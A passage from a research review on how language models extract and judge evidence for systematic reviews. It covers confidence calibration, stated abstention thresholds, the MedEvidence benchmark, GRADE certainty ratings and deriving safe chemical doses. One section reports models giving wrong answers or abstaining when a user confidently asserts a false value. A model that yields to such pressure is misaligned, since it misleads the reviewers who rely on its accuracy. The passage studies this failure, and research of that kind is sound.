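Zabaleta and Lin faced this problem with two open-ended fields, each paper's evaluation results and limitations, where many wordings could be correct. They used human labels for 29,724 of the judge's decisions, covering 100 papers, to correct its scores on the full set. Only 78% of the corrected estimates met their criteria for reporting in the main results. A team should likewise leave out a calibration figure when its judge is too unreliable to support one.

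After correction, the best models recovered 30% of the recorded evaluation results and 25% of the limitations. Some systems were much more precise, with up to 92% of their extracted results supported, but they recovered relatively little of the evidence. Such a system would have passed a calibration check on the released values alone, because that check doesn't measure how much the system left out.

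### What would settle the question

A direct test would use trials that have both a registry entry and a journal article. People would first check whether the two sources agree on each field, differ for a known reason, or conflict without explanation. Current models would then fill in the fields from the registry entry alone, the article alone, and both documents in each order. The models would need to be able to enter "in conflict", because if one source gives 12 and the other gives 14, nobody can mark either value as correct until the difference is explained.

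For each entry, the researchers would collect the stated confidence, the agreement among reruns and among different models, and a checking model's score. They would calculate AUROC separately for the fields where sources conflict. With 150 right and 150 wrong entries, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.80, or wider if many entries came from the same trials. The researchers should also train a conflict-aware score on some reviews and test it on others with different topics and types of document.

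If a confidence score separated right from wrong entries about as well in conflicting fields as in the rest, and continued to do so in new reviews, a threshold on that score could be used to choose which conflicts a system may resolve alone. If the AUROC stayed near 0.5, or reversing the order of the documents still produced opposite answers at high confidence, no threshold on that score would be safe. The system would then have to detect conflicts by comparing the extracted values, and either report both values or pass them to a person.

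## Whether a model can be told how cautious to be

A confidence score that ranks values well is useful only if something acts on it. A review team can have the model do this, by stating a threshold in the prompt or by training the model to abstain. Alternatively, the team can have the model answer every field and use ordinary software to withhold values that score below a cut-off. Stating a threshold adds one sentence to the prompt, while the software cut-off requires a score for every value and a set of checked fields to calibrate it.

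### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The December 2025 version, which Kalai and colleagues cite, ranks the possible outcomes when a model is unsure. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. For the 90-day deaths field, a blank is therefore better than a wrong count, and "probably 14" is better than a blank if 14 is right.

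The break-even probability depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which the ranking doesn't specify. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99 are both consistent with it. The Model Spec also includes defaults that users or developers can override, because OpenAI doesn't expect them to suit everyone. A team with its own tolerance for error would have to state that tolerance, and the model would have to act on it.

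Models respond to a blunt instruction about abstaining, but getting a particular level of caution from them is harder. With no rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told it never to abstain, it declined 1.5%, got 21.8% right and got 76.7% wrong. Only about 6 of the roughly 62 extra answers per 100 questions were right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

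### Following a stated threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow the number in the prompt. The test used the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the threshold stated in the prompt. Moon argues that following this rule well requires three things:

- Abstaining is a reply the model can give.
- The model compares the threshold with a probability of being right.
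- The model has a usable estimate of that probability and uses it.

A high abstention rate is evidence only that the model can abstain, because a model that declined to answer in nearly every case, at every threshold, would look cautious without following the threshold it was given.

Moon tested 12 versions of four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of the training that follows pre-training. The 1,000 short factual questions came from two public sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. On 500 of them, Moon also tried adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The percentages of questions on which the models abstained were:

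| Models | "I abstain" line | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | No | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Average of the 12 | Yes | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which made the rule stricter, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. At 93%, abstention had little room to rise, but Qwen3-14B's abstention had plenty of room and rose by only 3.4 points.

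Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at a threshold of 0.5 and then answer it at 0.9. Without the "I abstain" line, the models made such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did so on 40.1%. Stating a threshold might change a model's confidence in its answer, so some reversals may not be failures to follow the rule.

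Small changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, the model abstained 24% of the time when the rule was expressed as a 3-point penalty for errors, and 35% and 10% of the time with two other paraphrases. It abstained 55% of the time when the prompt gave no threshold and only asked it to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. A team that rewords its prompt between two batches of papers could unintentionally change how many fields the system fills.

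Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain these results. For 50 questions, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the stated probability is 0.8, the model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Some of them gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, which makes their results harder to interpret. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, so it could partly apply a threshold when it was given the probability, but it barely did so when it had to judge its own answers.

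Abstentions can also be hard to count. Without the "I abstain" line, 12.7% of replies were abstentions that said so in the first sentence, and another 7.7% were abstentions that didn't. Software that looked for a phrase such as "I don't know" at the start would have recorded that 7.7% as answers. An extraction form with fixed codes for empty fields avoids this problem.

### Larger models respond, but not by the right amount

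The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Their negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, mentioned earlier, mean that fewer than 75% of their answers were right at a threshold of 0.75 and fewer than 90% at 0.9.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in GPT-4o. They turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions and measured the model's confidence in each choice from its token probabilities, rescaled using separate questions. They then asked the same 1,000 questions again, adding an option to abstain and stating a confidence threshold between 0% and 100%.

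GPT-4o abstained more when the threshold was higher and when its earlier confidence was lower, as it should, but it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, yet at a threshold of about 46% it was as likely to abstain as to answer. The two studies don't contradict each other, because one used multiple-choice questions and the other used open ones. They suggest that the same number in a prompt can produce very different levels of caution.

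The prompt that worked for GPT-4o barely worked for Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results with that prompt show that it can respond to a stated threshold, but they don't show that it usually will.

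### Confidence does influence abstention

If models abstain because their confidence is low, better confidence estimates should improve abstention. Kumaran and colleagues tested that premise by changing Gemma's internal activity. They took the model's average activity on 25 questions where it was confident and subtracted its average on 25 where it was not. While the model answered 500 other questions, they added this difference to raise its confidence or subtracted the difference to lower it.

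Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without any intervention. When the researchers shifted its confidence as far as they could, abstention rose to 66.5% with lower confidence and fell to 7.0% with higher confidence. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to probability moving between the abstention option and the real answers. This is good evidence that confidence affects abstention, but the method partly builds in the result, because the researchers defined a confident question as one where the best answer had a much higher probability than abstaining. Adding the pattern from those questions would therefore be expected to reduce abstention.

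The extra caution improved accuracy only slightly. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 53.7% to 59.2% as the share it answered fell from 93% to 33.5%. Its confidence only weakly predicted which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.62.

### Earlier turns in the conversation

A model's caution also depends on what is already in the conversation. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave each of four openly available models questions it had previously answered wrongly. In some conditions, the prompt included that wrong answer, stated either by the assistant or by the user. They used the same passages with and without the earlier answer.

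The models differed greatly in how often they abstained when the documents were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. Gemma 4 31B abstained in 57.8% of responses, Qwen3.5 in 41.8%, gpt-oss-120b in 31.9% and Nemotron 3 Nano in 0.6%. When the documents did contain the answer, none of the four abstained in more than 2.4% of responses. Switching models may therefore greatly change a team's rate of empty fields, even with the same prompt.

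Wrong answers earlier in the conversation lowered accuracy even when the documents contained the right answer. When a previous assistant turn confidently stated the wrong answer, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 percentage points. When a user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 points for gpt-oss. On the questions that gpt-oss missed only under this pressure, it abstained more often than it repeated the user's claim. The second condition changed both the speaker and the wording, so the results don't show which mattered more.

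In the running example, suppose a reviewer writes, "I'm sure the article says 12. Please confirm." The model might leave the field blank because of this message, even though the article clearly gives 14. To avoid this, a team can extract each field in a new conversation and leave the existing value out of the prompt when it asks for a second reading.

### A cut-off outside the model

Software can apply a threshold exactly. Moon had each model answer every question, obtained P(True) for each answer, and used labelled questions to convert P(True) into a probability that the answer was right. The software released only the answers whose probability was above the threshold. Raising the threshold this way cannot increase coverage, because it can only remove answers. Coverage did rise with the threshold when the models read it in the prompt.

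The averages for the 12 versions were:

| Threshold | "I abstain" line: coverage | "I abstain" line: accuracy | External cut-off: coverage | External cut-off: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At 0.5, the external cut-off released roughly 33 right and 13 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 6 right and 1 wrong for the models' own decisions. The cut-off scored higher under the stated rule for all 12 versions. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be clear, and at 0.9 neither method did much better than answering nothing. When Moon compared the two at equal coverage, the cut-off had no clear advantage in accuracy, so its gain at 0.5 probably came from releasing more answers rather than choosing better ones.

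Those results used labels from the same question set as the test. When Moon calibrated the cut-off on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the cut-off let through 29% of answers and scored worse than both the "I abstain" line and never answering. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too strict but still scored better than the "I abstain" line at 0.5. Kotte's tests of thresholds on new datasets, described earlier, showed the same risk.

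The number of labelled questions matters too. For the released version of OLMo 3 7B at a threshold of 0.75, a cut-off based on 100 labelled questions scored worse than never answering. With 200 it scored better than never answering, and using all 2,540 improved it only a little more. With no labels, the model's raw P(True) scored far worse than never answering. A few hundred checked fields from different articles might therefore be enough to set a cut-off for one type of document.

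A team could also let the model enter "not reported" or "in conflict", which a person can check against the sources, but not a general "uncertain". The model would give a value for every other field, and the cut-off would handle doubts about whether that value is right. This would avoid the heavy abstention that the "I abstain" line caused, though a model might start using "not reported" to mean "uncertain".

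### Training a model to abstain

Training could make a model follow the threshold in its prompt. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 TriviaQA questions, using the external cut-off's decisions at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 as the correct responses. The trained model answered 31% of test questions at 0.5, 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75. But at 0.3, a looser threshold absent from training, it answered only 17%, when it should have answered more than at 0.5.

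Training on four thresholds worked better. This version answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it reversed its decisions on only 0.1% of questions, against 14.6% for the first version. At 0.4 and 0.6, which were not used in training, it scored above a model that never answers. But its decisions at untrained thresholds matched the external cut-off no better at the same threshold than at a neighbouring one, so it failed a test Moon had set in advance. It was also trained only once, and on more examples, so the improvement may not be due to the extra thresholds alone.

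More worryingly, when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, both versions answered at least 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, instead of 1% and 5%. Extraction prompts nearly always ask for short replies, such as a single number for a cell, so a team could remove the trained caution without noticing.

Moon also tried training the model to give better confidence estimates, which software could then compare with the threshold. On OLMo 3, two of the three trained versions gave a confidence of 29% for about 99% of their answers, which made their estimates useless for choosing between answers. The same methods worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where at a threshold of 0.75 both the trained decision and a cut-off on the trained confidence did better than never answering. Each result comes from a single training run.

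Moon reviews other attempts, which have also had mixed results. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a single model trained to adjust to the penalty stated in its prompt responded only weakly to it. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better, and they outperformed an external cut-off at high penalties. Che and colleagues found that rewarding abstention during training can lead a model to abstain on everything. Training therefore seems better at giving a model a fixed level of caution than at letting users adjust it. That may suit a team that applies one standard to all fields, but not one that needs a standard of 0.5 for publication years and 0.99 for fatal doses.

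### A test on extraction tables

These experiments used factual questions, and most tested what models remembered rather than what they read in a document. No published study appears to have varied a stated threshold on an extraction task. Researchers could do so with trial reports in which two people have already classed each field as reported, not reported or in conflict. Current models would fill in the same fields without a threshold and with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Researchers would also vary the wording of the instructions and use forms with and without codes for empty fields. In a separate run, the models would give a value for every reported field, and software would apply a cut-off calibrated on other reviews.

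The fields need to be hard enough for the threshold to matter. If a model is at least 95% sure of every number it copies, and that confidence is justified, it should fill in all of them at every threshold up to 0.9. Its abstention rate would stay flat even though it was following the rule. The test should therefore include scanned tables, figures that need calculation, and outcomes reported at several time points.

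At each threshold, the researchers would measure how many reported fields the model left blank, how accurate the filled values were, and how often it filled a field that it had left blank at a looser threshold. They would also compare the model's choices with those from the external cut-off at equal coverage. If the true accuracy is 95%, they would need about 240 filled values for an 80% chance of showing that it is above 90%, and more if many values come from the same trials.

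For some fields, the prompt should also state the probability that the proposed value is right, as Moon's did. If the model follows the threshold only when given this probability, it needs a better estimate of its own accuracy, which the team could supply from an external score. If the model ignores the threshold even when given the probability, a better score would help only if software, not the model, decided whether to leave the field blank.

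## Whether models judge weak and indirect evidence as expert reviewers do

A system can copy every number correctly and leave the right fields empty but still draw the wrong conclusion from the table. If two small trials both report fewer deaths with a drug, someone has to decide whether the trials show that the drug lowers deaths or are too weak to support that conclusion. No single passage contains the answer, so a checker can't look it up in an article. The system has to read several studies and conclude that an outcome is higher, lower or no different with the treatment, that the effect is uncertain, or that there are insufficient data.

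### How reviewers grade certainty

Health reviewers commonly rate the certainty of evidence with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They give each outcome a rating of high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one level for a serious problem, or by two for a very serious one. GRADE has five reasons for doing so:

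| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients knew which treatment they were getting, or many dropped out |
| Inconsistency | One trial found that the drug halved deaths and another that it doubled them |
| Indirectness | The trials enrolled adults, but the question is about children |
| Imprecision | So few patients died that the result fits both a large benefit and a large harm |
| Publication bias | Investigators with disappointing results seem not to have published them |

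The certainty rating affects how reviewers word their conclusion. They typically write that a drug "reduces" deaths when certainty is high, "probably reduces" them when it is moderate and "may reduce" them when it is low. When certainty is very low, they say they are very uncertain about the effect.

GRADE was designed for health research, but reviewers in other fields have adapted it. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of machine-learning research, started its comparisons of methods at low certainty because they were observational. After considering all five of GRADE's reasons for lowering certainty, the review rated every comparison low or very low.

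### Adult trials and a question about children

Suppose reviewers want to know whether a drug prevents deaths in children. Four sound trials in adults together recorded 280 deaths among 2,000 treated patients and 400 among 2,000 controls. The risk ratio is 0.70, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.80. If the question were about adults, the reviewers could leave the rating at high.

For children, the reviewers have to judge whether age is likely to change the effect. If the disease is the same and children absorb and break down the drug similarly, they might lower the rating by one level, to moderate. If the disease usually has a different cause in children, they might lower it by two levels or decline to use the adult trials.

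Even if the risk ratio is the same in children, the absolute benefit may be much smaller. If 20% of untreated adults and 5% of untreated children die, a ratio of 0.70 means 60 fewer deaths per 1,000 adults but only 15 fewer per 1,000 children.

The trial in children from the running example is direct evidence, but it is small, with 3 deaths among 80 treated children. If 4 of 80 controls died, the risk ratio is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 3.2. Reviewers would probably lower the certainty of this evidence two levels to low because of imprecision, so the adult trials may be the better evidence about children.

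A good conclusion would be that the drug probably reduces deaths in children, with moderate certainty, based on trials in adults. A system could instead report a 30% reduction in children without mentioning that the trials were in adults, or answer "insufficient data" because no large trial enrolled children. Both answers would be wrong even if the system had copied every number correctly.

### A test against Cochrane's conclusions

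In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested models on this kind of judgement. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024. Three annotators turned statements in the reviews' abstracts into questions, such as whether the risk of cholera after two years is higher, lower or the same with a vaccine compared with a placebo.

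The models received the reviewers' source studies but not the review. The annotators kept a question only if studies with usable numbers supplied at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. Each model wrote a rationale and then chose "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The right answer was "uncertain effect" when the reviewers had analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion, and "insufficient data" when they had found too little to analyse.

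In May 2025, DeepSeek V3 scored highest of 24 models, with 62.4% of answers correct (95% interval 56.4% to 68.5%). GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. The published percentages fit a total of 250 questions, not 284, so the scores probably exclude some questions.

Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They seldom chose "uncertain effect", and the better models often confused it with "no difference". This mistake could affect treatment, because "no difference" suggests a doctor can use either option, while "uncertain effect" means one of them may be much worse.

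Accuracy was higher when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain and when more of the individual studies supported the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when all the studies supported the conclusion and 41% when none did. Disagreement between studies was only part of the difficulty, since no model reached 60% on questions with a single study.

Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall performance fell by nearly 20%. This is limited evidence against prompting, because the prompt's grading table ranked studies mostly by type and did not take the model through GRADE's five reasons. The model also based its final answer on its own summaries, which may have left out numbers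 it needed.

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) added a 25th model in the version published under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but it did not beat DeepSeek V3. They also tested prompts with worked examples. Three examples raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 44.8% to 63.2%, perhaps because that model had often failed to follow the answer format, but lowered DeepSeek V3's score to 57.5%. Without the source studies, DeepSeek V3 scored 32.4%, so memorization of the reviews alone does not explain its performance. All these models are well behind current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to how a 2026 system would perform.

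### Different mistakes with the same score

MedEvidence counts every wrong answer equally, but the individual cases show several different faults:

| Question | What the studies reported | Review's conclusion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after CPR by untrained bystanders, without or with pauses for rescue breaths | Three trials, none with a significant difference; pooled risk ratio 1.21 (1.01 to 1.46) | Higher without pauses | No difference |
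| Fatigue with methylphenidate or a placebo | One trial, with a significant improvement in the drug group but not in the placebo group | No difference | Lower with the drug |
| A harmful immune reaction after early or delayed HIV treatment | Two trials with few events; one found a significantly higher risk; assessors in one knew who got which treatment | Uncertain effect | Higher with early treatment |
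| Coronavirus infections with daily testing or isolation of school contacts | One trial; rate ratio 0.96 (0.75 to 1.22) for infections with symptoms; much of the staff test data missing | Uncertain effect | No difference |

The CPR answer was wrong because three inconclusive trials can be conclusive when pooled. Ordinary statistical software would have prevented that error. In the fatigue trial, the model compared each group with its own starting point, whereas the review compared the two groups with each other. A significant change in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ.

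Only the last two cases are failures to doubt weak evidence, the fault that Polzak and colleagues emphasise. None of the 24 models in the original test answered the coronavirus question correctly. DeepSeek V3 also relied on indirect evidence about infections with symptoms, without noting that the question asked about all infections.

The benchmark is a limited test of how models judge indirect evidence in general, because the reviewers had already excluded most studies that did not fit their question. The closest test is the "insufficient data" questions, for which the annotators supplied studies that had the right treatments but not the right outcome, or that compared the treatment with a different control. Models did somewhat worse on these questions than on those with a clear effect. The benchmark does not test whether a model would treat adult trials cautiously when asked about children.

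### How far to trust the comparison

Cochrane's conclusions are judgements, and the annotators simplified them. They labelled both "X reduces Y" and "X may reduce Y" as "lower", so evidence of high and low certainty could have the same correct label. A model that answered "uncertain effect" for low-certainty evidence would be wrong under this rule, though many doctors would find that caution reasonable.

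The annotators also labelled "no significant difference" as "no difference", but a wide confidence interval that includes the possibility of no effect is not evidence that two treatments are equal. With the same data, one review team might write "no significant difference" and another that the effect is uncertain. Some of the models' confusion between no difference and an uncertain effect may therefore come from the reviewers' choice of words.

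The ICLR version compares the models with three clinicians who had no part in the project. Each clinician answered 20 questions from the same material as the models, taking about 10 minutes per question. They averaged 72%, and the best scored 75%. With only 60 answers, the gap between their average and DeepSeek V3's 62% could be due to chance. The clinicians agreed with each other only moderately, so even a careful expert might score well below 100%.

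Another objection is that the models saw only the abstract of 215 of the 329 articles. Abstracts often omit how many patients dropped out or whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, and the reviewers had used such details to judge risk of bias. But DeepSeek V3 did worse on questions where it had every full text (46%) than on those where it had only abstracts (64%). This suggests that missing text was not the main problem. It doesn't show that full texts are harmful, because the questions in the two groups differed and long documents are harder to use.

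The fall from 92% to 41% is harder to interpret, because Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to label whether each study agreed with the review. The model answered the question from each study alone, and the study counted as agreeing if that answer matched the review's. This makes the comparison partly circular, because for a question with one study, "all sources agree" means only that DeepSeek V3 had already answered correctly from that study. Two clinicians each repeated the labelling on 50 questions and agreed with the model 74% of the time on average.

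### Evidence strength inside the model

A model's internal activity might contain information about weak evidence that its answers leave out. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested for this in 22 openly available models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The study used 20,611 short medical claims, each graded high, moderate, low or very low for strength of evidence. It tested whether a simple classifier could predict each claim's grade from a model's internal activity, and also asked the model to state a grade.

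On 3,093 test claims, the classifier was right 47% of the time for the typical model. The models' stated grades were right 22% of the time and were almost unrelated to the true grades. Six models gave no usable grades unless the prompt included examples. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about evidence strength that their answers do not reflect.

The classifier's score of 47% is slightly below the 48.5% it would have got by always answering "low", the grade of 1,501 of the test claims. It did rank claims better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.72 across the four grades. But a classifier that used only the words and letter patterns in the claims reached 0.79, and adding the models' internal activity to its inputs made it worse.

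Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that the signal comes largely from vocabulary and that the grades are strongly confounded with the source of each claim. Nearly all the "very low" claims came from one database of trials, and the "high" claims came mostly from two other sources with their own writing styles. When the classifier was trained on two grading systems and tested on a third, its AUROC fell to 0.52. Larger models did no better than small ones, which would be surprising if the classifier had detected real expertise.

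The models also had little chance of stating the right grade, because they saw only the claim and not the study behind it. About 96% of the graded claims came from the trial database, where the grade depended on how the trial ranked on an automated risk-of-bias score. Even an expert could not tell how well a trial was run after reading only that a drug had reduced pain.

About three quarters of the claims graded "high" describe medical practices that later trials overturned, and the dataset grades them by the support they seemed to have before those trials. A model that knew about the later trial and called the evidence weak would have been marked wrong. The study therefore shows that these models' stated grades for isolated claims are useless, but it is weak evidence that the models understand evidence strength and fail to express it.

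### Abstaining on scientific claims

A system can split a claim into parts and check each one, instead of asking a model to grade the evidence. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, had six language models, including GPT-5.2, divide claims into conditions and mark the critical ones. A separate small model then scored how strongly each sentence of the evidence supported or contradicted each condition. The system rejected a claim if the evidence contradicted any critical condition, and accepted it only if the evidence supported all of them. Otherwise it answered "not enough information".

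The system also calculated its confidence in the whole answer and abstained when that confidence was too low. For each critical condition, it subtracted the strongest contradiction from the strongest support. It then used the largest absolute difference across the conditions as its confidence.

This formula handles indirect evidence oddly. For example, the system might check the claim that the drug reduces deaths in children against trials in adults. The condition "the drug reduces deaths" might have 0.95 support and 0.02 contradiction, a gap of 0.93, while "the effect applies to children" has a gap of only 0.02. The system would correctly answer "not enough information" because evidence about children is lacking, but its confidence of 0.93 would come from the evidence that the drug reduces deaths.

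Conflicting evidence can produce about the same confidence as evidence that does not mention the subject. If a claim has one condition and the evidence both supports and contradicts it at 0.90, the confidence is zero.

Abdaljalil and colleagues report that abstaining on low-confidence answers often halved the error rate. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions that each come with one abstract, mild abstention had the opposite effect. These are the error rates when the system answered every question and when it answered about 80% of them:

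| Model that wrote the conditions | All questions | 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 65.6% |

All six error rates rose slightly, so the answers the system withheld first were no worse than the ones it kept. Any large gain must have come from withholding many more answers.

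The other test set, SciFact, pairs scientific claims with evidence sentences. All six versions were right about 40% of the time, and answering only 80% of the claims lowered the error rate by about 10 percentage points. But when the researchers switched off the evidence check, the system answered "not enough information" every time and scored 100%. Every test claim must have had that label, which suggests either a very unusual sample or a mistake in loading the data. So the SciFact results can't show whether the system distinguishes supported claims from unsupported ones.

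Neither result shows how well GPT-5.2 judges evidence, because the small model did all the checking. Splitting the questions into conditions may even have lowered accuracy, which rose from 35% to 55% on PubMedQA with GPT-5.2 when the researchers left out that step.

### Knowledge, expression or training

When a model answers "no difference" where the reviewers wrote "uncertain", it may have failed to detect the weakness in the evidence, it may have detected the weakness but not reported it, or its training may have favoured definite answers. These explanations call for different remedies, and the existing studies do not distinguish between them.

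A better test would use reviews published after the models' training data ended, with the full text of every study and the reviewers' judgement on each of GRADE's five reasons for downgrading evidence. At least three other experts would grade the same evidence, to show how closely experts agree. Each model would answer factual questions about the studies, such as how old the patients were and how many dropped out. It would then rate each of the five reasons and, in a separate run, give only an overall conclusion.

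Wrong answers about dropouts or ages would mean that the model had misread the studies. If it got these right but rated the five reasons differently from the experts, the problem would be in how it judges evidence. If its ratings matched the experts' but its overall conclusion was too definite, the problem would be in how it expresses certainty. In that case, a review team could have software work out the certainty level from the ratings.

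Researchers could test the effect of training by comparing openly available models before and after the stage that turns them into assistants. If both versions rated the five reasons equally well but the assistant chose "uncertain" less often, that stage would be a likely cause of the difference. Researchers could also train a model on graded reviews from some medical fields and test it on others, to see whether it had learned to judge evidence or had only learned the vocabulary of particular topics. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% would take about 350 questions per version, or fewer if both versions answered the same questions.

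The researchers should also make pairs of studies that differ in one fact, such as whether the patients were adults or children. For a question about children, the rating for indirectness should change and the other four should usually stay the same. The two texts would be nearly identical, so vocabulary could explain little of any change in the model's internal activity. If a classifier trained on other studies detected the difference but the model's stated rating did not change, the model would probably have information that its answer did not use. If the classifier did not detect the difference and the rating did not change, asking the model to express more doubt would probably make it more cautious about strong and weak evidence alike.

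## Conflicting toxicity studies in chemical risk assessment

Regulators who set limits for chemicals in food rely mainly on animal studies, because feeding people a suspected poison for years would be unethical. Reviewers who doubt that adult trials apply to children can call for a trial in children, but these regulators can seldom call for a human trial. The animal studies often disagree, and regulators must still set a single number.

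### From animal doses to a safe dose

Toxicologists give groups of animals different daily doses of a chemical and compare each group with one that gets none. The highest tested dose with no harmful effect is the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL). The lowest dose with a harmful effect is the lowest observed adverse effect level (LOAEL).

Regulators then divide by uncertainty factors, typically 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If a study has only a LOAEL, they commonly divide by a further 10, because the harmless dose must be lower than any dose the researchers tested. For contaminants in food, European regulators call the result the tolerable daily intake (TDI). The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) defines it in *Bisphenol A and other bisphenols* as an estimate of how much a person can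 consume over a lifetime without appreciable risk.

A NOAEL depends on which doses the researchers chose. If they give rats 5 and 50 mg/kg and see harm only at 50, the NOAEL is 5, although harm might begin anywhere in between. Researchers can also miss harm when they test small groups. If a dose harms one animal in ten, a group of ten will show no harm 35% of the time. Where the data allow, EFSA therefore fits a curve to the results at all doses and uses a point on the curve instead of the NOAEL.

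### Two studies with a 50-fold gap

Suppose two rat studies of an invented chemical disagree. Study A reports a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) of 5 mg/kg a day. Study B found harm at 1 mg/kg a day, its lowest dose, so it has only a lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL). Dividing A's dose by 100 gives a safe dose of 0.05 mg/kg a day, and dividing B's by 1,000 gives 0.001 mg/kg a day. For an adult weighing 70 kg, the daily limit would be 3.5 mg based on Study A or 0.07 mg based on Study B.

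The difference between the two animal doses accounts for a factor of 5 in this 50-fold gap, and the convention of dividing LOAELs by 10 accounts for the rest. Some regulators divide by 3 instead when the effect is mild, which would narrow the gap to 15-fold without changing any data.

Averaging the two doses gives 3 mg/kg, and dividing by 100 gives a limit of 0.03 mg/kg, which is 30 times the limit that study B supports. This calculation treats 3 mg/kg as a harmless dose, although study B found harm at 1 mg/kg.

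Toxicity studies that seem to disagree may not actually conflict, and reviewers can check this by comparing the studies' conditions. If study A measured liver damage in adult rats and study B measured learning in rats exposed before birth, both results could be right. Regulators would then normally start from the effect that occurs at the lower dose. If the studies measured the same effect in the same strain over the same period, the disagreement must come from chance, an error or an unreported difference between the studies.

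For study B, the right entry in the NOAEL field is "not reported", with the reason "harm at the lowest dose tested". The reason saves a reviewer from writing to the researchers for a number that doesn't exist. A system under pressure to fill the field could go wrong in several ways:

- It could enter 1, the LOAEL. Dividing by 100 would then give 0.01 mg/kg, ten times too high.
- It could enter 0.1, the LOAEL divided by 10. This looks like a tested dose, but the division is a regulator's convention and not a result of the study.
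- It could enter 0, the dose of the control group, which would make the safe dose zero.

Units can cause equally large errors. Researchers often mix the chemical into feed and report its concentration in milligrams per kilogram of feed. A rat that eats 5% of its body weight a day gets only 0.05 mg per kilogram of body weight daily from feed containing 1 mg/kg.

Supporters of the four views would record the safe dose differently:

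| View | Entry for the safe dose |
|---|---|
| Resolve to one answer | 0.001 mg/kg, under the rule "use the lowest value from a sound study", with 0.05 kept in another column |
| Answer only above a set reliability | Blank, with the reason "conflicting studies" |
| Report sources separately | 0.05 from study A and 0.001 from study B, each with its effect, dose and uncertainty factors |
| Have people check | No final value until a toxicologist has confirmed the doses and units and compared the studies |

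Always using the lowest value is cautious, but it lets one badly run study set the limit, so someone has to decide which studies are sound. Leaving the field blank makes sense because overestimating a safe dose can do serious harm, but people continue to be exposed while the field is empty.

These differences matter less for the fields used to derive the safe dose. A system can copy "NOAEL 5" and "LOAEL 1" with high confidence under any of the four views. The dispute is about the safe dose itself, which no study contains and depends on judgement.

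### Bisphenol A

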